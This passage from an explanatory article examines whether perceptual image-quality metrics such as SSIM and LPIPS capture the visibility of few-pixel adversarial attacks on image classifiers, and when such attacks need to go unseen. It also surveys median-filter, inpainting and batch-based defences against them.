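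The two pictures look very different. The first has faint noise everywhere, just below the strength at which Sen and colleagues' median participant noticed such a change. The second has 88 black or white dots on an otherwise unchanged photograph, each changed by about eight times the amount at which half the participants noticed changes to scattered pixels. A mid-grey pixel can change only half as much as a black one, so reaching the same PSNR would take about 352 mid-grey pixels.

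### Why SSIM dilutes specks

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two images. For each position of the window it calculates the means $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$, the variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$, and the covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ of the original and altered values:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

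The constants, normally 0.0001 and 0.0009 for pixel values from 0 to 1, prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, and the picture's score is the average over all windows.

Within a single window, SSIM reproduces the masking effect that PSNR ignores. For example, when one mid-grey pixel turns white in an 11 by 11 window with equally weighted pixels, the score falls to about 0.31 if the window is otherwise uniform. It falls only to about 0.98 if the window has a texture with a standard deviation of 0.2.

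Averaging over the windows then removes most of this information. A changed pixel affects only the 121 windows that contain it, and a 224 by 224 photograph has about 50,000, so a white pixel in the middle of an even grey wall lowers the overall score only to 0.998. Fifty changed pixels affect at most about 12% of the windows in such a photograph, whereas ten can affect nearly all the windows in a CIFAR-10 image.

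In the 88-pixel example, the specks again touch at most about 12% of the windows, so the picture would score about 0.88 even if all those windows scored zero. Dense noise of 8 levels can score lower. *RAID* (2025), a collection of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports an average SSIM of 0.85 for changes of up to 8 levels. The picture with 88 dots would therefore probably have a higher SSIM than the one with dense noise.

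### LPIPS and DISTS

LPIPS compares a neural network's responses to the two images, on the theory that a network trained to recognise objects has learned which differences matter. To test and tune it, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, collected 484,000 human judgements on patches of 64 by 64 pixels. In the main task, people saw an original and two distorted versions and chose the one closer to the original. In another task, they saw two patches for a second each and said whether they were the same. Network responses matched people's judgements far better than PSNR or SSIM did.

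The distortions in LPIPS's training data included blur, compression, shifts, colour changes and several kinds of noise. In every kind of noise, the changes spread over the whole patch, and none was salt-and-pepper noise. This matters because *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?* (2018) found that LPIPS can follow human ratings less closely on distortions missing from its training data.

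DISTS also uses a neural network but separates texture from structure. It compares the average strength of each kind of response over the whole picture, and how closely the two pictures' patterns of response agree. This makes it tolerant of harmless differences, such as one patch of grass in place of another. In *Image Quality Assessment for Perceptual Image Restoration* (2020), its correlation with human ratings on traditional distortions was 0.64, compared with 0.42 to 0.60 for two versions of LPIPS, 0.40 for SSIM and 0.36 for PSNR. But averages over a whole picture should change very little when only 50 pixels are altered, so DISTS may be even less suited to isolated specks than the other measures.

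Which of two sparse changes is worse can also depend on the metric. *XSPA* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2026) altered 1,532 pixels, about 1% of a 384 by 384 picture, in a thin X, and compared this with altering the same number of pixels at the positions that most affected the classifier. Each value could move by up to 64 levels in both cases.

| Score | Pixels in an X | Most influential pixels | Better score |
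|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (higher is better) | 34.2 dB | 34.6 dB | Influential pixels |
| SSIM (higher is better) | 0.973 | 0.961 | X |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.065 | 0.086 | X |

None of the three accounts for an X being a familiar shape, which people might spot more easily than scattered dots. The title and abstract call the attack imperceptible, but the appendix calls the evidence mixed and uses only "sparse" and "low-coverage" to describe what the data directly support.

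### Has anyone checked the metrics on specks?

Two large collections of rated pictures include impulse noise, meaning salt-and-pepper noise and similar specks. Ponomarenko, Jin and colleagues describe TID2013, which has 3,000 pictures made from 25 originals with 24 types of distortion at five strengths. KADID-10k has 10,125 pictures made from 81 originals, and *A comprehensive evaluation of full-reference image quality assessment algorithms on KADID-10k* (2019) tested 29 metrics on it.

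*Tampere Image Database 2013 TID2013, version 1.0* reports that, over all distortions in TID2013, the rank correlation with human scores was 0.640 for PSNR and 0.637 for SSIM. The best metric it lists, FSIMc, reached 0.851. These figures are weak evidence of how well the metrics rate specks, which are only one of the 24 distortion types.

HDR-VDP is a program that predicts visible differences from a model of the eye. Its *Comparison of quality metric* gives separate results for impulse noise, using the older TID2008 collection. The program's rank correlation with human scores had a magnitude of 0.87 overall and 0.84 for Gaussian noise, which affects every pixel, but only 0.67 for impulse noise.

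The noise levels in TID2008 overlap only partly with those of sparse attacks. Most distortions in the dataset range from a PSNR of about 30 dB at the mildest level to about 21 dB at the strongest, which is equivalent to changing 0.1% to 0.8% of the pixels by the full intensity range. A typical sparse attack on a photograph therefore lies near the mildest level or below it. People also rated the quality of these pictures rather than the visibility of the distortions, and someone can notice a speck without thinking much worse of the photograph.

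Comparing the *GreedyPixel* user study with the scores in the same paper is the closest thing to a test of the pixel count on sparse attacks. The table shows the paper's results for ImageNet photographs and the ResNet-50 network. AutoAttack and GFCS, two existing attacks, make small changes to many pixels.

| Attack | Cap | SSIM | LPIPS | Judged indistinguishable, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
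| GreedyPixel | 4 levels | about 1 | 0.0002 | 49 |
| GFCS | 4 levels | 0.978 | 0.0229 | 43 |
| AutoAttack | 4 levels | 0.955 | 0.0343 | 38 |
| GreedyPixel | None | 0.985 | 0.0232 | 20 |
| BruSLe (50 pixels) | None | 0.977 | 0.0616 | 2 |

SSIM gives BruSLe's specks a better score than AutoAttack's faint noise, although people found 48 of the 50 BruSLe pictures distinguishable and only 12 of the AutoAttack ones. LPIPS ranks those two attacks in the same order as people did, but it scores uncapped GreedyPixel and GFCS as almost equally close to the original, although people judged them very differently. Both metrics also rank uncapped GreedyPixel ahead of AutoAttack, the reverse of the human ranking.

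On CIFAR-10, both metrics rank the same kinds of attacks in the order the participants did, with BruSLe last on both SSIM (0.876) and LPIPS. This fits the argument about averaging, since a speck takes up a much larger share of a small picture. The comparison is rough, because the scores are averages over about 1,000 images and the participants judged only 50 per attack. Still, it suggests that a good SSIM or LPIPS score doesn't prove that a sparse change to a large photograph is hidden.

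### Using a metric as the limit

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses a perceptual metric, LPIPS, to define which changes an attacker may make. It allows any change whose LPIPS distance from the original stays below a fixed limit. The researchers wanted one limit that would cover many kinds of attack, so that a defence built for it would also resist unseen attacks. A network trained this way kept 32.5% accuracy when an attacker could choose among five kinds of attack, compared with 12.3% for a network trained on changes of limited L2 size.

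To check the limit against human judgment, participants on Mechanical Turk saw an original and an altered photograph for one second each, a quarter of a second apart, and said whether the two were the same. The test covered seven attacks at three strengths each. The average LPIPS distance for an attack correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that participants called different. They called only 4.1% of identical pairs different.

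None of the seven attacks was sparse. They included noise of limited L2 or L-infinity size, compression artefacts, small warps, colour shifts and two attacks built on LPIPS. The correlation is also between averages for whole attacks, so it is weak evidence of how well LPIPS predicts the visibility of a particular change.

The formula gives a reason to doubt that the limit would work for specks. Laidlaw and colleagues divide the squared differences between the network's responses by the number of positions in each layer. If one isolated speck adds a squared difference of $s$ in a layer with $w$ by $h$ positions, then $k$ specks that are far apart give a distance of about

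$$d = \sqrt{\frac{k\,s}{w\,h}}$$

Doubling the picture's width and height therefore halves the distance, so a limit that just excludes ten specks in one picture would allow about forty in a picture twice as wide and high. Viewers may take longer to find a speck in the larger picture, but each speck is as bright as before.

An attacker can also exploit such gaps. A high average correlation describes changes already collected, whereas an attack searches for the most effective change within the limit, so it tends to find cases where the metric is wrong. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) acknowledges that attackers can optimise against quality metrics and that the metrics can disagree on adversarial images, so it reports nine scores, including PSNR, a version of SSIM, LPIPS and DISTS. Using several metrics guards against a weakness in any one of them,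 but these four all average over the picture, so they may all underrate a few bright specks. *RAID* more cautiously treats a low LPIPS as evidence only of low measured distortion, not of a change too small to see.

A visibility score for sparse perturbations should depend on the most visible spot instead of the average. One candidate divides each pixel's change by its just-noticeable difference and takes the largest ratio. With Chou and Li's thresholds, which run from 3 to about 34 levels, the dense change of 8 levels gets a ratio of at most 2.7, and the 88 flipped pixels get at least 7.5. The score separates two changes that PSNR treats as equal. It would still miss the combined effect of adjacent faint pixels, and it would need testing on people.

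## Does a few-pixel attack have to go unseen to matter?

A few-pixel attack has to go unseen only if someone looks at the image, recognizes the specks as tampering and can still reverse the classifier's decision. Many researchers assume there is such a person. Croce and Hein, for example, consider very sparse attacks especially dangerous, but note that the large change to each pixel may reveal the attack. They therefore consider changes that are both sparse and hidden a more realistic threat.

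In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system whose attacker would need a change that nobody could tell from the original, but found no compelling example. They call their scenarios sketches, so this is weaker evidence than a survey of actual attacks. They also accept that a subtler change helps an attacker, who can deny it more easily and may get to use it for longer.

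Some of their scenarios do include a human observer. In one, guards patrol a building whose cameras look for banned faces. The guards don't know every banned face, but they would stop anyone who seemed to be wearing a mask. The intruder has to look unsuspicious, but the guards have no original for comparison. So the argument counts against the side-by-side sense of imperceptible much more than against the *unsuspicious alone* sense.

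### Content filters

The viewers of the pirated boxing match mentioned earlier want the attacker to succeed, and a few specks would bother them no more than the cropping does. Someone who posts compromising pictures to harass a person faces neutral viewers, but only needs the victim to stay recognisable. In both cases, the attacker only has to preserve the picture's meaning.

Users of such sites can inspect and report images, but only after publication, and by then the attack may already have succeeded.

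Borji extends the point to any system that runs at scale. Nobody can police every input, and a service that verifies millions of faces would lose its purpose if a person had to check each one. His article is a position piece without data on how often people check, and it passes over the possibility of checking a sample. Suppose a company inspects 1% of its images at random, and its inspectors notice the specks in 90% of the altered images they see. A single altered image gets through 99.1% of the time. The chance that a hundred of them all get through is

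$$(1 - 0.01 \times 0.9)^{100} \approx 40\%$$

If the specks were so faint that inspectors noticed only 10% of them, that chance would be about 90%. Visibility matters a good deal to an attacker who wants to continue for months, though hardly at all to one who needs to succeed only once.

An attacker who can choose the image may not need to alter it. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. No inspector could spot this attack, because it changes no pixels. The CIFAR-10 network that Zhong and Liu attacked misclassified 6.1% of unaltered images, so an attacker who tried 20 random ones would find at least one error about 72% of the time.

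Gilmer and colleagues also tried crude, visible changes on a network trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 to every pixel of an MNIST digit. No one had yet broken this defence within that limit. When the researchers altered only the background around the digit, with no limit on the size of the change, the network got every image wrong. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle produced an error after a median of six tries. A one-pixel-wide line from edge to edge covers about 28 pixels, close to the average of 32 that the saliency-map attack changed, and drawing it takes no knowledge of the network.

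### When a person repeats the classifier's work

Other researchers had suggested that a driver might alter a licence plate so that traffic cameras misread it, or a fraudster might alter a cheque so that a machine reads a larger sum. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that either attack would be worthwhile. People can review traffic camera photographs, and a driver who receives someone else's ticket can contest it, so a misread plate mainly guarantees a human review. A bank teller who compares the picture of the cheque with the transaction will reverse it.

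Hiding the change wouldn't help in either case. The teller only needs to read the amount, and a perturbation that leaves the cheque looking normal leaves the true amount legible. Gilmer and colleagues expect attackers to prefer methods that also defeat the reviewer, such as a clear spray that overexposes any photograph of the plate, or traditional forgery.

The effect of a few-pixel attack on a medical scan depends on whether a doctor reads the scan. Croce and Hein name medical diagnosis as a safety-critical use of classifiers without working through a case, but the reasoning about cheques also applies here. If a doctor reads every scan independently, the doctor's diagnosis stands whether or not the specks are visible. If the software sorts the scans and passes on only the suspicious ones, no doctor opens an altered scan that the software has labelled normal, so the specks can be as bright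 as the attacker likes.

Invisibility matters most when a doctor glances at the scan but relies on the software's answer. Bright specks might prompt a closer look, but they might also pass for a detector fault. In a mammogram, tiny bright spots can be calcium deposits, which doctors look for.

### A camera on a vehicle

Nobody looks at the frames from a car's camera before the car acts on them, so it doesn't matter whether a person could see the altered pixels. The difficulty for the attacker is getting into the camera or the computer behind it to change those pixels, and someone who has managed that could presumably replace the whole frame.

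An attacker on the roadside has to alter the scene rather than the image file, for instance by putting stickers on a stop sign. Borji sees no reason for such a change to be subtle, since the attacker can wait until nobody is around. Gilmer and colleagues ask why the attacker would bother with the classifier at all, since knocking the sign over takes no expertise and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also fall over or go missing when there is no attacker, so the designers of self-driving cars have to plan for that anyway.

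The pixel count also describes a sticker poorly, because a sticker changes a solid block of pixels that grows as the car approaches.

### Faults, dirt and limited access

The pixel count makes more sense when there is no attacker. Croce and Hein treat their unbounded attack as a test of how well a classifier works despite failed pixels, a sticker or dirt. Nobody is trying to hide these faults, so it doesn't matter whether they are visible.

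Failed pixels resemble the output of such an attack. *Strategies for Robust Image Classification* (2020) describes a dead pixel as permanently black and a stuck pixel as red, green, blue or a combination of these. Croce and Hein's search tries these colours. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes real defective pixels as typically isolated, but its fault-simulation software draws them as small clusters, which it enlarges with image resolution so that they stay visible.

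However, one faulty sensor element can affect more than one pixel. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) attributes broken pixels to radiation or faults in the sensor's readout electronics. Its simulated defects spread into neighbouring pixels to account for demosaicing, in which a camera works out each pixel's full colour from several sensor elements. Dirt on a windscreen is even less like a scattered perturbation, since it covers a patch and is usually out of focus.

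The fullest use of the idea comes from astronomy. In *DeepAdversaries*, Ćiprijanović, Kafkes and colleagues (2021) trained two networks to classify simulated galaxies as spiral, elliptical or merging. They used the one-pixel attack to stand in for compression errors, cosmic rays, readout errors and dead camera pixels, and found that it easily changed the classification. They then trained the networks on low-noise and high-noise images together to make them rely on features common to both. This moved the networks' internal responses to an original image and to its misclassified one-pixel version up to 2.3 times further apart, which they take as a sign of greater robustness.

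An attack exaggerates what a fault would do. The search picks the most damaging position and colour for each picture, while a dead pixel sits in the same place in every picture the camera takes. If the search fails, a random fault would probably do no harm, but a successful search doesn't show how often a real fault would do harm. The astronomers' processing also clips the brightest and darkest 0.1% of values in each image, which would reduce the effect of many real cosmic-ray hits.

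A limit on the number of changes can also represent an attacker with limited access, if each change has a downside for the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues accept such a limit in one earlier study of spam filters because the study gives a realistic reason for it. They reject the same limit for malicious software, whose authors can rewrite a program in countless ways and have no reason to alter only a few of the features that a classifier examines. Image files are closer to the malicious software case, because someone who can edit one pixel can usually edit them all.

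### What software can catch

An attack may fail even if no person looks at the image, because software can inspect every image. But software and people detect different things. For example, the hidden-message detector that Dong and colleagues used was better at catching dense changes too faint to see than at catching conspicuous specks.

Other software is much better at removing specks. The simplest is a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Suppose a white pixel, at 255, has eight neighbours between 118 and 124. The median of the nine values is also between 118 and 124, so the filter removes the speck. A speck survives only if at least five of the nine pixels have changed in the same direction, and a few-pixel attack rarely changes that many together.

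Zuo, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples*, built a detector that also relies on the changed pixels being extreme in value and isolated. It marks values close to either end of the range, but leaves out naturally bright areas such as sky and any connected group too large to be a speck. It then fills in the marked values from their surroundings, a technique called inpainting. A small neural network compares the picture before and after this repair to detect tampering. The classifier can also simply use the repaired picture.

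They tested this on 1,000 untouched and 1,000 altered CIFAR-10 pictures for each of two attacks. The original classifiers got every altered picture wrong.

| Attack | Altered pictures detected | Untouched pictures flagged | Right answers after median filter | Right answers after inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | 97.1% | 5.5% | 79.8% | 87.3% |
| Saliency-map attack | 99.7% | 0.0% | 85.3% | 96.1% |

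The last column makes the repair look somewhat better than it is, because Zuo and colleagues tried nine combinations of thresholds on these same pictures, and the two figures come from different combinations. With the thresholds that work best against the first attack, the result for the second falls to 88.8%. Repairing untouched pictures does little harm, as a network that had classified 1,000 of them correctly still got 95.6% right afterwards.

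Even a low false-alarm rate is a burden when attacks are rare. A version of the detector trained on both attacks flagged 2% of untouched pictures. On a site that receives a million pictures a day, 100 of them altered, it would catch nearly all 100 but also flag about 20,000 unaltered ones. If people have to sort through the flagged pictures, it matters again whether they can see the altered pixels.

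### Detection in batches

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer detector that tests images in batches rather than one at a time. It checks whether a batch of incoming images could come from the same source as a reference set of clean ones. To do this, it compares how widely the classifier's internal responses vary from image to image, and how unstable the responses to each image become when it adds a little random noise. To set the alarm level, it repeatedly pools the two sets, splits them at random and measures the difference each time. It raises the alarm only if the real difference exceeds about 95% of the random ones, which keeps false alarms to about 5% of clean batches.

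The detector was tested on CIFAR-10 against Sparse-PGD, with limits of 10, 20, 50 and 100 changed pixels, and against an attack that limits the L1 size of the change. Its detection power (the share of altered batches that set off the alarm) was 1.000 in nearly all settings and slightly lower for the weakest L1 attack.

These figures apply to batches made up entirely of altered images. Zhou and colleagues tested smaller shares using a dense attack with changes of up to 4 levels. The alarm went off 90% of the time with 20 altered images in a batch of 50, but only 35% of the time with 10. By their analysis, when the altered share halves, the method needs about four times as many images to detect the attack equally well. The method suits a service that faces a sustained attack, but it would almost certainly miss one altered scan or cheque among thousands of ordinary ones. Harmless changes in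 the incoming images can also set off the alarm if they shift the same measurements, so flagged batches need a closer look. Zhou and colleagues suggest passing them to other defences or to people.

### When the attacker expects the detector

Attackers who know about a detector can try to fool it along with the classifier. Zuo and colleagues tested this by building their own repair step into the attack, which then evaded detection on 7 of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures. Earlier researchers had used a similar approach to defeat an older detector every time. Zuo and colleagues attribute the difference to the attack's goal of changing as few pixels as possible. As the search reduced the number of changed pixels, the share of them with extreme values rose to about 90%, and attempts to hold that share below 80% succeeded on only 5% of pictures. An attacker could make smaller changes to more pixels, but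 the attack would then be less sparse.

The 7% is only a lower bound. Zuo and colleagues tried one kind of informed attack on small pictures, and they leave open whether other attacks would do better and whether the detector works on large photographs. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 other defences that proved weaker than first reported once other researchers attacked them.

Zhou and colleagues report testing the newer detector against an informed attacker only with dense changes. Its power fell from 1.000 to 0.818 on batches of ten images but was 1.000 on batches of 30 or more. The measure of variation between images did about as well on its own as the full detector against sparse attacks, but here its power fell from 1.000 to 0.186 on batches of ten. The detector's near-perfect scores against few-pixel attacks therefore apply only to attackers who don't know that it is there.
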